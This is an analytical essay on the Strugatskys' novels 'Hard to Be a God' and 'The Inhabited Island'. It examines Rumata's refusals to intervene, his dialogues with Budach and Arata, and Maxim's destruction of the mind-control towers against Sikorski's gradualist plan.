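When Rumata hears of the arrest, he gets drunk with Baron Pampa. At first he secretly takes sobering pills and breaks up eight fights before anybody dies, but then he stops taking the pills. He feels a foul joy at being free of everything human. He knows exactly who is guilty, and he wants to hack left and right, set fires, and throw people from the palace steps onto the pikes and pitchforks of the crowd. He comes round at dawn on waste ground, remembering a fight but not with whom. His swords are notched but the blades are clean,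 so he has still killed nobody.

### The coup

Rumata next accuses Reba, in front of the king, of kidnapping Budach. The rules allow him to say what he likes at court, and the accusation is true. Reba, who is ready for it, apologizes, explains that he had feared for the king's safety, and presents another physician as Budach. Reba has promised this impostor the post of royal physician and told him to give the king a potion, which turns out to be poison. The king dies, and Reba has the impostor executed for murder.

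The following night, Rumata takes his turn guarding the young heir to the throne. Dozens of Reba's men burst in, and as Rumata fights for his life he sees them kill the prince. Monks of the Holy Order then slaughter the killers. A man willing to kill might have done better, but he would probably also have failed against so many. Rumata missed his opportunity earlier, when he could have asked why Reba had an answer ready and taken the boy somewhere else.

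Meanwhile Vaga's gangs loot the city with Reba's secret encouragement. The looting gives Reba a reason to call in the Order, whose troops dispose of both the gangs and the grey guardsmen. By morning Arkanar is a province of the Order with Reba as its governor. Rumata had expected chaos if Reba were murdered, but Reba brings it about himself. Rumata draws a general law from the night only when it is too late to use it, in a later account that Gerhard quotes: "wherever grayness triumphs, black robes come to power".

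When the monks bring Rumata to him, Reba explains that he has had him watched for a long time. He says that the real Don Rumata is dead and that the impostor's gold is purer than any that people on the planet can make. The impostor also fights better than any swordsman in the kingdom, but has never killed anyone in a duel. Rumata's obedience to the rules has helped to give him away, because noblemen in this country kill each other over cards, and a brilliant duellist whose opponents all survive attracts notice. Reba concludes that some demonic power stands behind Rumata and will take revenge if he dies, so he offers a truce.

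Rumata could probably kill Reba at this point, but that would break the central rule, and the Order already holds the city. He accepts the truce and uses it to get the real Budach and Baron Pampa out of prison. He also has two long conversations about what a god owes to people, one with Budach and one with the rebel leader Arata, whom he refuses to arm. The country around him is lost, but judged by what the Institute asked of him, this is his most effective day, because he has killed no one and has saved one of the finest physicians in the empire.

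### Kira

Kira is the eighteen-year-old daughter of a court clerk. Her father copies denunciations and bloodstained interrogation records, and her brother, a sergeant in the grey companies, beats prisoners at home. She has fled to Rumata's house and offered to work there as an unpaid servant. He has promised to take her to a wonderful place very far away.

After the coup, Kondor warns Rumata that Reba may use Kira against him. Stormtroopers have already broken into the house and killed his young servant, Uno. Rumata smuggles people across borders as part of his work, and no rule mentioned in the book would keep him from sending Kira out of the city that day. But he sees Budach off first, trusting his own abilities and his contacts among soldiers and criminals, and thinking there is time.

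A unit of soldiers arrives to seize Kira, believing that Rumata is out. In the confusion, a crossbowman shoots her through the window, and she dies in Rumata's arms. As the soldiers break down the front door, he draws both swords and waits for them.

The novel doesn't show the massacre, but in the epilogue Pashka describes it to Anka, his and Anton's childhood friend. The observers' space station had gone on alert when the attack on the house began, but everything happened too fast. The observers flooded the whole city with sleeping gas, and by the time they reached Anton, he had cut his way to the palace and, it seems, killed Reba.

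The Institute could put an entire capital to sleep with gas without killing anyone, and it could carry off a reigning king in a submarine, so it could have arrested Don Reba without bloodshed at any time in those three years. It used such means only to recover its own staff. It may have had good reasons, since the country could have fallen apart just as badly after a kidnapping as after a murder. But Rumata and Kondor both argued as if the only options were to kill Reba or do nothing, although kidnapping him was also possible.

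Gerhard takes a generous view of the killings. She thinks that being a god means suppressing pity, so Anton embraces his humanity when he fights as a man who has lost someone. She cites the critic Mark Amusin, who calls the outburst a rebellion against the laws of history and against instructions from above. Grief is human, but what Anton does on the way to the palace is very close to what he longed to do on the drunken night, when he was happy to be rid of everything human. He had also told himself that people like the soldiers in his way were hardly to blame. It seems more accurate to say that he became the noble scoundrel Kondor had warned him about, with grief as a very good excuse.

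### The one-way road

The book opens on Earth, years before the main story, when Anton, Pashka and Anka slip away from their boarding school for a day in the forest. They play William Tell, and Anton aims a crossbow from thirty paces at a knotted scarf on Pashka's head but deliberately shoots high. Later they come to an abandoned motorway with a rusty "no entry" sign. Anton calls the road "anisotropic", meaning that traffic may go only one way. He is sulking because Anka is angry with him, and he walks on past the sign alone. On the way home he tells Pashka that he found a ruined bridge and the skeleton of a fascist chained to a machine gun.

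Pashka thinks of this again in the epilogue. He says the road was one-way, like history, and that Anton went back along it and met a skeleton in chains. Albanese, in *È difficile essere un dio*, connects the image with what she sees as the novel's apparent denial that anyone can really influence history. The image may not support so broad a claim, because a one-way road rules out going backwards but doesn't stop anyone from helping others forward. The image fits Anton better. He was born into a peaceful future and went to live as a feudal lord, and after nearly six years he killed like one. The chained gunner also resembles an agent whom others have fixed to his post with a weapon, though Anton's orders were never to use his.

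Gerhard's main argument is that the brothers rejected the Marxist sequence of historical stages and replaced it with a cyclical view of history. In Arkanar, fascism appears centuries too early for the Marxist sequence, and Anton loses his faith in it. Gerhard treats any regime that oppresses the masses, destroys culture and controls thought as fascist, so in her reading fascism can appear in any century. She compares the brothers' cyclical view to Nietzsche's eternal return, the idea that in endless time a limited number of possible events must repeat forever.

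The first half of this is convincing. The observers have a theory of stages, events refute it, and the people who trust it most are the slowest to notice. (Gerhard is less reliable on the plot. She writes that the visitors from Earth persuaded the locals that they were gods, when in fact they hide their powers as well as they can.)

The cyclical half is harder to accept. A disaster can recur without history going in circles, just as a second epidemic can occur even though medicine has progressed. The road in the prologue also runs in only one direction. And Gerhard herself quotes a passage in which Rumata thinks that the scholars he is trying to save belong, without knowing it, to a distant but inevitable future, and that a society that destroys them will rot. He no longer believes that the Institute knows how or when that future will arrive, but he still believes that it will.

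## "Hard to Be a God": what a god could give, and why Arata is refused weapons

On the day after the coup, Rumata has two conversations about what a powerful visitor owes to people who suffer. They come at the end of chapter eight and in chapter nine of the Strugatskys' novel, not long before Kira's death. The first is over lunch with Budach, the physician he has just freed from prison, who thinks they are playing a theological game. Afterwards Rumata finds the rebel leader Arata in his study. Arata, who believes Rumata is a god, wants his weapons.

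### Budach's advice to God

Budach has good reason to want a different world. When Rumata came to fetch him, the monk in charge thought Budach had probably already been burned at the stake. Reba had wanted a poison that would take several hours to work. Budach refused and laughed at the threat of torture, so the torturers brought in about ten children from the street, none older than ten. Reba said he would try every herb in Budach's bag on them until he found the right one. Budach says the king died as a result.

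Even so, Budach starts by defending the social order. He argues that nobody can reduce the amount of evil in the world, since people don't agree on what it is. A drought, for example, ruins the farmer and enriches the grain merchant. He says common people will always admire their oppressors and hate their liberator, because any slave can imagine being the master, but hardly any can imagine freeing others without reward. He describes society as a pyramid with the king on top, as stable as a heap of grain. He would like many things to be different, but he thinks complaining is as pointless as a tree resenting that it cannot run from the axe.

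Rumata then asks Budach what he would advise God to do to make the world good. Budach enjoys the question and makes one suggestion after another, while Rumata answers on God's behalf.

| Budach asks God to | Rumata's answer | What the answer rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give people plenty of food and wine, clothing and shelter | The strong will take it from the weak, who will stay poor | Power |
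| Bring cruel rulers to their senses | Cruelty is their strength, and without it they would lose their places to others who are cruel | Power |
| Punish the cruel, so that the strong lose the wish to be cruel | The strongest of the weak would replace them and be cruel too, until God had to punish everybody | Power |
| Let people have everything, and stop them from robbing one another | They would forget how to work, lose their taste for life and become domestic animals that God must feed and clothe for ever | Dependence |
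| Give them less, and gradually | Gradually, they will get what they need for themselves | A doubt that they need help |
| Make them love work and knowledge above everything | This would replace one humanity with another | Identity |
| Destroy them and create them again in a better form, or else leave them alone | God pities them too much to do that | No argument |

### Bread and the strong

The answer about bread is plausible in Arkanar, where the nearest baron would probably seize a cartload of free flour, but it depends on how easily the strong can take the gift. A baron cannot confiscate a patient's recovery from a fever, or the knowledge of how to treat the next one. Even with bread, a lord who needs living peasants has a reason to leave them some, and a family that keeps a third of the flour is less hungry than before.

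If one gift of bread fails, that is evidence about gifts that are easy to steal and come without protection, not about all aid. Rumata has spent the day giving aid that works. That morning he grabbed nine iron bracelets, which the Order issues to people it has cleared, from a clerk's chest, and he later put two of them on Budach's wrists. When the old man could hardly stand, Rumata gave him a stimulant pill, then clean clothes and a lunch of salad and pancakes with jam. Nobody took any of it away, and Budach shows no sign of becoming dependent on Rumata.

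The answers about rulers have a more serious argument behind them. Where men gain power by violence, a ruler who turns gentle is likely to lose it to someone who hasn't, so reforming rulers one at a time achieves little. The late king has just lost his kingdom to a more ruthless minister. Rumata goes further and treats strength and cruelty as almost the same thing. When the strongest people go, someone else by definition becomes the strongest, but that person need not be cruel. Rumata comes from an Earth whose ruling council consists largely of teachers and doctors, so he knows that a society can have powerful people without cruelty.

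Rumata also overlooks deterrence. Budach wants punishment to make the strong lose their desire for cruelty, but Rumata answers as if it would only remove them and let others take their place. He doesn't consider that a new ruler who had watched God punish the last one might behave better, or might become more secretive.

Bogumil Jarmulak, a pastor in Poznań, reads the conversation as a warning to people who think they could run the world better than God (*Let us Fix the World*, Theopolis Institute, 2021). He argues that anyone who tries to fix one thing breaks several others, and would do better to start with himself. But the conversation is an odd defence of God, because an almighty being could make bread that nobody can steal. Rumata's remarks about power make much more sense if they describe the limited power of the 250 historians, who have a few helicopters. Starting with oneself is good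 advice for a man with a plan for all mankind, but it would not have freed Budach from his cell.

### Domestic animals

Budach asks God to give people everything and also to keep them from robbing one another. Rumata can no longer object that the barons would steal it, so he argues instead that abundance would make people idle. Saul made the same prediction in "Escape Attempt", where he expected Earth's colony to end up looking after fat idlers.

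The Strugatskys' own Earth fits poorly with the prediction that plenty alone destroys the taste for life. Its people have everything they need, and Rumata's generation did not have to build that plenty itself. Yet most people there still want to work, and some, including Rumata, volunteer to live for years in the blood and stench of places like Arkanar.

The more convincing part of Rumata's objection is the phrase "from my hands". People on Earth can maintain the machines that feed them and change how they use them, but the people of Arkanar would depend on a source of food they could neither understand nor repair, and they would starve if it stopped. Whoever controlled the supply would also control them, however kind he was. This is a strong objection to feeding a whole planet from outside forever, but a much weaker one to teaching people to grow more food, since they could keep the skill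 after the teachers left.

Budach comes close to proposing gradual help when he asks God to give less at a time. Rumata replies that people will gradually take all they need on their own. This is the worst answer he gives Budach, who lets it pass with an embarrassed laugh. Rumata identifies no harm in gradual help. He says only that people will eventually manage without it, and as the two men talk, carts piled with corpses creak past the window. His answer would also leave the Institute's work without a purpose, since it sent him and its other observers to prepare for gradual improvement. It also contradicts what he told his colleagues in the hut before the coup.

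### Another humanity

When Budach asks God to make people love work and knowledge above all else, Rumata stops objecting that the plan would fail and says he could do it. He means this literally. He remembers that Earth had intended to try something similar, which the planners called "positive remoralization", using hypnotic emitters on three satellites above the planet's equator.

He objects that it would deprive humanity of its history. He asks whether replacing one humanity with another would differ from wiping out the existing people and creating new ones in their place.

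Taken literally, this seems wrong. That morning Rumata met a lame blacksmith called Kikus, who has eight children and owes his master five gold pieces. If a satellite made Kikus love learning overnight, he would still have the children, the limp and the debt. His neighbours would say that he had changed, but they wouldn't think he had died.

But Budach's wording helps Rumata's case, because he wants work and knowledge to be the *only* meaning of people's lives. A Kikus for whom that was true would care about his eight children only so far as they helped him with his work, which makes it easier to see why somebody might say the old Kikus had gone. He would also have had no part in the change. People sometimes come out of a war, a conversion or a long argument with quite different values, but they take part in the process and can usually say something about what led them there. Nobody would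 have asked Kikus, and he would love geometry because of a machine he had never heard of.

So the objection is stronger as a complaint about the method than as a claim about who survives it. Even then it doesn't apply to every change. In the prison Rumata walked past pupils of the Patriotic School taking their final examination in torture. One of them was looking forward to working on a butcher from his street who used to pull his ears. Suppose the satellites removed only the pleasure that boys like this take in hurting people. They would still be the same boys, and probably much as they would have been had they gone to a better school. One could still worry about who controls the satellites and what he might remove next, but that isn't the worry Rumata puts to Budach.

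Earth itself has no general objection to altering minds, since it conditions its own observers, though they agree to it and it wears off.

### Why Rumata cannot leave

Budach thinks for a while, then asks God to wipe people out and create them again in a more perfect form, which Rumata has just described as a horror. Then he has a better idea and asks God to "leave us be and let us go our own way" (in Olena Bormashenko's English translation). Rumata answers slowly that his heart is full of pity and that he cannot do this.

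Rumata can refuse Budach's request for non-interference without contradicting himself, even though he led Budach to it by rejecting every other proposal. Budach's proposals all concern humanity as a whole. Rumata can believe that no single gift would put humanity right and still be unable to walk past a man on his way to the stake. Budach himself is alive to make the request only because somebody interfered a few hours earlier.

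History is also less abstract to Rumata than it was in the Institute's lecture rooms. Walking home through the burnt city that morning, he composed a textbook paragraph about the coup, with "centrifugal processes" in the old empire and the reactionary feudal groups behind the Holy Order. He imagined schoolchildren reading it in a future communist republic of Arkanar, and silently asked them whether they knew how the burning bodies on the posts had smelled. He has this day of violence fresh in mind when he defends the people's right to their history at lunchtime.

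Budach also probably cannot decline help on everyone's behalf. He takes the question for a game, so he is not refusing a real offer, and he is a famous scholar who will be out of the country by the next day. Kira, who has been listening, might have given God different advice. She understands that Rumata was speaking about himself, and she looks at him with horror and hope.

### Arata asks for lightning

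People once called Arata "the Beautiful". The brand on his forehead dates from an uprising of three thousand enslaved shipbuilders. He lost an eye to a baron's mace when five thousand imperial guards destroyed his army of twenty thousand peasants. He got his hump in another duchy, where starving people besieged the duke after seven years of plague and drought. The duke offered them a pardon, freedom and much cheaper drink. Arata begged the rebels not to believe the duke, so their own commanders beat him with iron rods and threw him into a cesspit to die. As a young man he had captured a pirate fleet and tried to turn it into a free republic of sailors, but the attempt ended in a drunken bloodbath. More recently, Reba personally tore out his fingernails.

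Arata is the only person on the planet for whom Rumata feels neither hatred nor pity. In feverish dreams, Rumata sees himself as Arata, a man who has been through every hell and earned the right to kill killers.

Arata has arrived on the monks' ships, disguised as one of them. He expects the people of Arkanar to rise up with axes within a year, and he intends to lead them so that they kill the right people instead of one another. Earlier that day, Rumata had tried to suggest a similar idea to Kikus, who hoped to stay safe by bothering nobody. Rumata told him that ten thousand men in the city were as poor as he was, but Kikus didn't see what followed from this. Rumata concluded that such men felt fear but not yet anger. Arata can rouse that anger, and Rumata readily offers him money, but Arata also wants lightning to use as a weapon.

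Rumata once rescued Arata by helicopter and afterwards tried to explain where he came from, pointing out the Sun, a tiny star in the night sky. Arata, who hates priests, concluded to his annoyance that they were right and all-powerful gods lived up there. Since then he has asked Rumata for the gods' power whenever they meet, because he can't think of anything better a god could do with it than give it to him.

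This time Arata demands a reason for the refusal. He points out that he has never begged anybody for anything and that Rumata came to him uninvited, and he asks whether Rumata came to amuse himself. Rumata then thinks, in the words of the title, that it is hard to be a god.

He asks what Arata would do with the lightning. Arata says he would burn the "gilded" nobility like bedbugs, their families to the twelfth generation, their castles, their armies and everyone who defends or supports them. When only freed slaves remained and there was peace, he would give the lightning back.

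This should be enough for a refusal. The list would include Baron Pampa, whom Rumata pulled out of a torture chamber a few hours earlier, Kira's brother, and a great many babies. Rumata mentions none of them aloud. He says only that Arata is mortal, and that he is terrified of what would happen if the weapons passed into less clean hands. He calls this argument trivial compared with his main one, but it is a good one. Arata's comrades have betrayed him again and again, and the next traitor would inherit weapons that nobody on the planet could resist.

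Rumata keeps his main argument to himself. He imagines that the revolt succeeds and Arata becomes king, the only good and wise man in his kingdom. Out of kindness, Arata gives land to his companions. The land is useless without serfs, so they acquire serfs, and the most loyal rebels become counts and barons. Rumata reflects that this has already happened on Earth and on Arata's planet. This fits Budach's remark over lunch that a slave can easily imagine being a master.

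Rumata's forecast that a victory would only produce new barons is believable, but it isn't really an argument against lightning, because it applies to any successful revolt, including one won with axes. If he believes it, it is hard to see why he is paying for the axes. Lightning would, however, let the rebels burn whole duchies, which they cannot do with axes. That difference in the scale of killing would justify funding the revolt but refusing the lightning better than the reason he considers most important.

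It is also strange that Rumata doesn't share his forecast. He has got used to deciding what the local people are able to understand, and he tells Arata that the forecast would be beyond him. Yet Arata has just supplied half of the argument himself by complaining that his victories turn into defeats and his comrades into enemies. If Rumata had told him the rest, Arata might have had an answer, or thought of giving his companions something other than land. The warning would have been easy to give and would have endangered nobody, and no baron could have stolen it.

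### "You shouldn't have come down from the sky"

They sit in silence while Arata eats. Rumata knows he is right but somehow feels humiliated by it in front of Arata. Then Arata tells him that he should never have come down from the sky, a line that heads the Strange Horizons (2015) review of the novel. Arata says the visitors only do harm, and Rumata gently replies that they harm nobody.

This isn't true. Over lunch he had worked out that his accusation at court helped Reba to plant the false Budach and shift the blame. Rumata had certainly been useful to Reba and the Order, but they would have been dangerous without any visitors, so Gerhard goes too far the other way when she attributes the novel's appalling events to the historians' interference.

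Arata describes a different harm, saying that the prospect of Rumata's help has weakened his will. He used to rely only on himself and fight every battle as if it were his last. Now he feels Rumata's strength behind him and catches himself holding back for later, decisive battles in which the god will take part. He says Rumata should go home for good, or else hand over the lightning or at least his "iron bird", or draw his swords and lead the army himself.

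Rumata had warned Budach that people who receive everything will stop making an effort, but Arata is making less of an effort because he is counting on help he has not received. His ally may never come, and only the ally knows whether he will. Counting on such help can leave a person worse off than expecting none, because he gives up precautions he would otherwise have taken.

Kira had run into the same problem that morning, when she begged Rumata to stay at home. He told her that strong people were protecting them both, and she asked where they had been looking when the soldiers killed Uno. He said that they had been a little late this time but were watching again. He believed it, and Kira let him go, but the strong people were late again when the soldiers came for her.

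Arata exaggerates when he says that the visitors *only* do harm, since without the helicopter he would be dead. Their departure would not undo the harm either, because he would still know that they existed and might return. He lacks a clear account of what help he can count on. Rumata has met most of his requests with silence or a change of subject, which someone as persistent as Arata could easily mistake for hesitation. If Rumata had told him at the start that he would always get gold but never weapons, and explained why, Arata could have planned his battles accordingly.

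### Rescue and smaller requests

Neither conversation is a strong argument against rescuing particular people. Once Budach is across the border, Reba cannot easily take him back. Budach will earn his own living there, and he will be the same man with the same opinions. Rumata's objections about power, dependence and identity therefore hardly apply to his own rescue work, but they don't settle whom he should rescue. He saves scholars, but only advises Kikus, who has eight children and no learning, to stay indoors.

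The scenes also don't show what would happen if Earth offered help openly and people could accept or refuse it. Budach does not know that he is talking to someone with real powers. Arata knows that but misunderstands nearly everything else, and he asks for the most dangerous thing available, so the case against arming him is weak grounds for refusing a town that asks for a doctor. His confusion about the Sun suggests that an honest offer would take a lot of explaining, which the observers make little attempt to do. On the night after Budach asked God to let people go their own way, they slip a huge dose of sedative into his drink, and Rumata carries him to bed so that they can talk freely.

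Rumata does not answer Arata's smaller requests. One is for a helicopter, which is not a weapon like the lightning and has already saved Arata's life. Rumata might have had good reasons to refuse that too, but he gives none. Arata turns to Vaga the Wheel, an old comrade whose men sold Arata to Reba. Arata caught up with Vaga at the port that morning. He says that in their line of work half a friend is always half an enemy. Then he pulls up his hood and asks whether the gold is in the usual place.

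## "The Inhabited Island": an amateur wrecks a professional's plan

In "Hard to Be a God", Earth's planners considered using hypnotic emitters on satellites to change the character of a whole planet. In "The Inhabited Island" (1969), a government on the planet Saraksh has built a similar system on the ground and uses it every day to stay in power. Two men from Earth come across it and disagree about what to do. Rudolf Sikorski is a professional with a secret, long-term plan for the planet. Maxim Kammerer, a castaway who knows nothing about Sikorski or his plan, destroys the system's control centre.

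Boris Strugatsky recalled that the brothers set out to write a harmless adventure about a young communist of the 22nd century because publishers had been turning down their more serious work. The magazine Neva serialized it in 1969. The book edition came out in 1971, with the many changes the censor demanded.

### The towers

Saraksh has roughly the technology of Earth in the mid-20th century and has recently been through a nuclear war. An anonymous group called the Unknown Fathers rules the country where Maxim lands. Towers all over the country broadcast a signal that acts on the brain, but the government says they are there to shoot down ballistic missiles.

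For most of the day the signal is weak and takes away most people's ability to doubt. It makes them believe whatever newspapers, radio, teachers and officers tell them but contains no message of its own, so those who control the press also control what the country thinks.

Twice a day the towers send out a much stronger burst. The constant conflict between the propaganda and what people see around them puts them under strain, which the burst releases in a fit of joy and devotion to the Fathers. This suggests that the signal doesn't completely blind them, since people who noticed nothing wrong would have no strain to release.

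The weak signal has no effect on a small minority, and the burst gives them agonizing headaches. The government calls these people degenerates, or "degens", and blames them for terrorism, which the public believes because of the signal. TV Tropes' *Prisoners of Power* lists their treatment under "Fantastic Racism". The headaches also make them easy to find. As Taran points out, the Legion, the regime's military police, judges an applicant by whether he sings patriotic songs during the burst or writhes in pain, whatever he writes on his application form.

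The Unknown Fathers are degens too. They get the same headaches as the people they hunt, and they can rule only because they are among the few who can still think clearly. Other degens are dangerous to them for the same reason.

Most of the rebels don't know any of this. They think the towers exist to hurt them and mark them as outsiders, and they blow the towers up to stop the pain. The rest of the population sees traitors destroying the country's missile defences.

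### Maxim changes sides

Maxim explores space as an amateur, which his family does not consider a serious occupation. Gallerix's *"Inhabited Island" by Marina and Sergey Dyachenko, summary*, an outline of the screenplay for the 2008–09 film, begins with the twenty-year-old hero arguing over the radio with his grandmother, who scolds him for being immature. Moments later something hits his ship. He lands safely, but the locals find the ship and destroy it because they mistake it for an automatic weapon left over from the war.

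Maxim cannot explain who he is. The air on Saraksh bends light so strongly that the horizon seems to curve upwards, and the inhabitants believe they live on the inside of a sphere. They think nothing exists outside it, so they assume that a man who says he comes from another world is ill. The commander of a nearby labour camp sends Maxim to a research institute, which treats him as a mental patient.

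At first Maxim thinks of himself as Robinson Crusoe among friendly natives. He gets lost in the capital and makes friends with Gai Gaal, an earnest corporal in the Legion, and Gai's sister Rada, a waitress. The signal gives Maxim neither joy nor pain. His immunity protects him, but it also keeps him ignorant for a long time, because he sees his friends become ecstatic twice a day and feels nothing that would explain it.

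Gai persuades Maxim to join the Legion to protect the people. Maxim then learns that its work includes executing captured rebels. Taran recalls the civilian who quotes a literary classic while sentencing them to be shot. Maxim refuses when his captain orders him to execute several prisoners, including a woman. The captain shoots him and leaves him for dead, but Maxim's unusual body recovers. He joins the rebels, helps them blow up a tower, and ends up in the labour camp near the place where he first landed. A fellow prisoner there, a leader of the underground, tells him what the towers do.

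By this time Maxim has fought on both sides with equally good intentions, and each side has given him a false account of the towers. Kirkus Reviews' *Prisoners of Power*, a review of the 1977 English translation, describes him as "rashly leaping" into the underground's affairs. He is rash, but he could hardly have waited until he understood the country. Earth doesn't know where he is, he has no ship, and the one person on Saraksh who could explain everything to him is in disguise.

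### Using the towers for good

Maxim decides to rid the planet of the towers. Some of the rebel leaders would rather capture the control centre and use the signal for their own ends. They know what the towers are for and have kept this from their fighters, who die attacking the towers.

There are good reasons to capture the towers. While the signal is on, the rebels can't win over the public peacefully, because it makes people believe the newspapers, whatever truthful leaflets say. New rulers could also use the signal to convince people of the truth that degens are ordinary citizens with a medical condition. The persecution might then stop within a day, an outcome that a degen hiding in a cellar could reasonably want.

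Switching the signal off is also dangerous. When Maxim takes Gai to the far south, beyond the reach of the towers, Gai suffers something like drug withdrawal before he begins to think for himself. The towers already broadcast at two strengths, so whoever controlled the centre could presumably lower the signal gradually while doctors prepared for the effects, which might spare people the worst of the withdrawal.

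The main objection is that the signal works by stopping people from thinking critically, so it cannot teach them to do so. People who believe in tolerance only because of the towers would give it up as soon as somebody else took control of the broadcasts. As long as the rebels relied on the signal, they could change what the public believed, but the public would be just as helpless as before.

Good rulers would also lose their means of learning that they were wrong. Suppose they introduced a farming policy that ruined the harvest. The hungry farmers would believe the official explanation and cheer for the government twice a day. The rulers could still count sacks of grain, but nobody outside their own circle could tell them that the policy was bad. They also couldn't ask the public whether it wanted the towers, since people under the signal would agree to whatever the government recommended.

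Even if the first people to capture the centre were honest, others would want to take it from them. A rival would need to win over only a few guards and technicians, and the whole country would then believe he had always been its rightful ruler.

The most defensible use would be a single broadcast. Somebody could take over the centre, tell people what the towers had done to them, explain the symptoms they were about to have and where to get help, and then shut down the signal for good. People would believe the warning because of the signal, but everything in it would be true, and they could check it afterwards. The risk is that the new owners would find a reason to make a second broadcast, and probably a good one, since the country would still have a war to end and food to share out.

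### The Sorcerer's warning

Maxim escapes from the camp to the radioactive south, where mutants live in the ruins left by the war. He hopes to raise an army from them. They refuse, because any likely outcome of an invasion would destroy what is left of their society.

One of them, a mutant known as the Sorcerer who has extraordinary mental powers, tells Maxim that his conscience is spoiled by constant attention. It moans at the slightest discomfort, and his reason bows to it instead of shouting at it and putting it in its place. Maxim's conscience dislikes the existing order, so his reason hurriedly looks for a way to change it. But the order, the Sorcerer says, has its own laws, which come from the desires of huge numbers of people and can change only when those desires do. Maxim is therefore trying to remake the desires of millions to match his own, an effort the Sorcerer calls laughable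 and contrary to history.

The Sorcerer adds that a mind deafened by conscience can no longer tell what is good for people from what it imagines to be good for them. If Maxim replies that people in his world cannot live with a bad conscience, the Sorcerer says, he could stop living, which would be quite a good solution for him and for others.

This description fits Maxim well. He has just asked sick, exhausted people to start a war because he cannot bear what is happening in somebody else's country. He can tell from the strength of his feeling that something is wrong, but not whether his remedy will work, and he has tended to treat the two as the same.

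The Sorcerer's theory of social order fits the country of the towers much less well. He says that an order rests on what the masses want, and that an outsider should not replace their desires with his own. But the Fathers have already replaced those desires, and they do it again twice a day, so people's enthusiasm for the government is no evidence of what they would want if they could think about it. Destroying the towers would remove one outside influence on their desires without replacing it with Maxim's. The Sorcerer's argument applies much better to the plan to capture the towers and use them for good.

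Once the towers were gone, people who could now think freely might still want the Fathers, or a war with their neighbours. Maxim would then have to decide whether he had freed them to make up their own minds or only to agree with him.

At least Maxim asks the mutants. He tells them openly what he wants, they understand the danger better than he does, and he accepts their answer. Earth's agents in the cycle rarely give anybody the chance to turn them down, and Kikus the blacksmith didn't know that anyone had plans for him.

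Maxim next considers seeking help from the Island Empire, a powerful state overseas. TV Tropes jokes that the surviving powers on Saraksh all seem to be competing to be the most evil, and the Empire is a strong candidate. Maxim gives up the idea when he finds evidence aboard one of its white submarines that its forces routinely massacre civilians. Taran describes the submarine's commander as an intellectual and a Nazi, which makes him a counterexample to Maxim's earlier assurance to Gai that intelligence and education are always good.

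### The control centre

Maxim gives himself up just as the Fathers decide they need a small, victorious war against Honti, their northern neighbour. The army puts him in a penal battalion at the head of the invasion. The attack fails, and many of his friends die, including Gai. Maxim barely survives a nuclear explosion.

An agent of one of the Fathers then brings Maxim back to the capital, clears his name and offers him a good job in a secret research institute. This Father, known as the Wanderer, is Sikorski. His nickname is unrelated to the Wanderers, the hidden civilization whose machines Anton and Vadim found on Saula. Maxim accepts the job, but still nobody tells him that his employer comes from Earth.

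Another of the Fathers, the state prosecutor, nicknamed Smarty, has noticed that the signal does not affect Maxim. (Taran remarks that only intellectuals and criminals on Saraksh go by nicknames, and that the rulers and the gangsters have a lot in common.) Smarty wants to overthrow the other Fathers, so he tells Maxim where the control centre is and asks him to capture it. Nobody born on Saraksh can get inside, because a second kind of signal, which causes crushing depression, protects the centre. Maxim is then to use the broadcasts to disable Smarty's rivals and convince the country that Smarty is its ruler.

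Maxim pretends to agree. Once inside, he destroys the centre, and the signal stops throughout the country.

Smarty's plot matters when judging what Maxim did, because it shows how insecure the centre was. One ambitious official and one immune young man could have captured it in an afternoon. If Maxim had refused to take part, Smarty might have lost his only chance or found somebody else. Either way, leaving the centre intact would not have put it safely under Sikorski's control.

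### The quarrel with Sikorski

Sikorski catches up with Maxim after the explosion and reveals who he is. He is furious because he has worked his way into the ruling group to improve life on Saraksh gradually, and a boy who didn't know he existed has just wrecked the plan.

Sikorski tells Maxim that withdrawal from the signal may drive up to 20% of the people insane, in a country already short of doctors and medicines. The economy is close to collapse, much of the soil is radioactive, and famine is coming. With the Fathers' authority gone, there may soon be anarchy. The Island Empire is also preparing to invade, and Sikorski had planned to stop it with the depression signal, which Maxim has also destroyed.

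Maxim has no solution to any of these problems. He knows how to destroy a building, but the country now needs people who understand inflation and can grow food in poisoned ground. The withdrawal should not have surprised him, since he had watched Gai go through it and could have asked himself what would happen when everybody had the same symptoms at once, with nobody well enough to look after them.

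But Maxim refuses Sikorski's order to go home. He will stay and help however he can, and he is still glad he destroyed the mind-control center, because the people can now decide their own future.

This answer is better than it may sound to someone who is hungry. While the towers worked, nobody could find out what the public wanted, so Sikorski's slow reforms had no more consent behind them than the Fathers' wars did. However patient he was, consent would be impossible until the signal was turned off.

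That is a good reason to turn it off, but it doesn't explain why Maxim had to do so without warning, before anyone had stored food or trained nurses. If Sikorski had left the towers standing for another year, he could still have destroyed them afterward, but Maxim couldn't undo his choice. Waiting was also dangerous, which Sikorski leaves off his list. The Fathers used the towers to send people cheerfully into a war with Honti that ended in a nuclear explosion, and the next war might have been worse. Sikorski also never gives Maxim a date by which he would have shut the system down.

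His plan for the Island Empire deserves more sympathy. A signal that makes an invading army too miserable to fight would leave both the soldiers and their intended victims alive. Most people would prefer it to a nuclear bomb, which states on Saraksh are quite ready to use. But the defence depended on the same centre that kept the population obedient, so as long as there was an enemy across the sea, Sikorski would have had a respectable reason to keep the centre running.

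Sikorski also bears some of the blame for the explosion, which ten minutes of honest conversation with Maxim would probably have prevented. Sikorski's own agent had found Maxim and given him a job, and Maxim would have listened to a man from home who knew about the famine and the invasion. Sikorski kept his identity secret so that the people of Saraksh would not find out about Earth. But this also deprived him of help from the only other person who might have shared his aims, and Maxim planned his attack without knowing the harm it would do.

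### Does shared danger give a right to act?

Šindelář gives Maxim an undisputed moral victory over Sikorski. He argues that the loss of his ship makes Maxim part of the planet's history, whether he likes it or not, rather than a god who has come down among mortals or even a real Progressor. Saraksh is his home, and he only wants it to be as good as possible. He risks his life without expecting any help from Earth, which makes his conduct highly ethical, unlike that of the professionals. His suffering has earned him the right to act and to speak for everyone on the planet. Šindelář says it doesn't matter in this context that Maxim ruins the professionals' plans.

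This argument has some merit. Someone who must live with the results has a strong reason to care about them, and Maxim shows his good faith by staying when he could leave. He has also been a guardsman, a prisoner and a soldier in a penal battalion, so he knows things about the country that an official in the capital could easily miss.

But Maxim does not share the most important risk. Šindelář writes that only his greater strength and endurance set him apart from the locals, but this overlooks his immunity to the signal. When the towers stop, up to a fifth of the people may lose their minds, and Maxim is certain not to. He chose to risk dying in the attack on the centre, but he imposed the risk of madness on the locals without anyone asking them.

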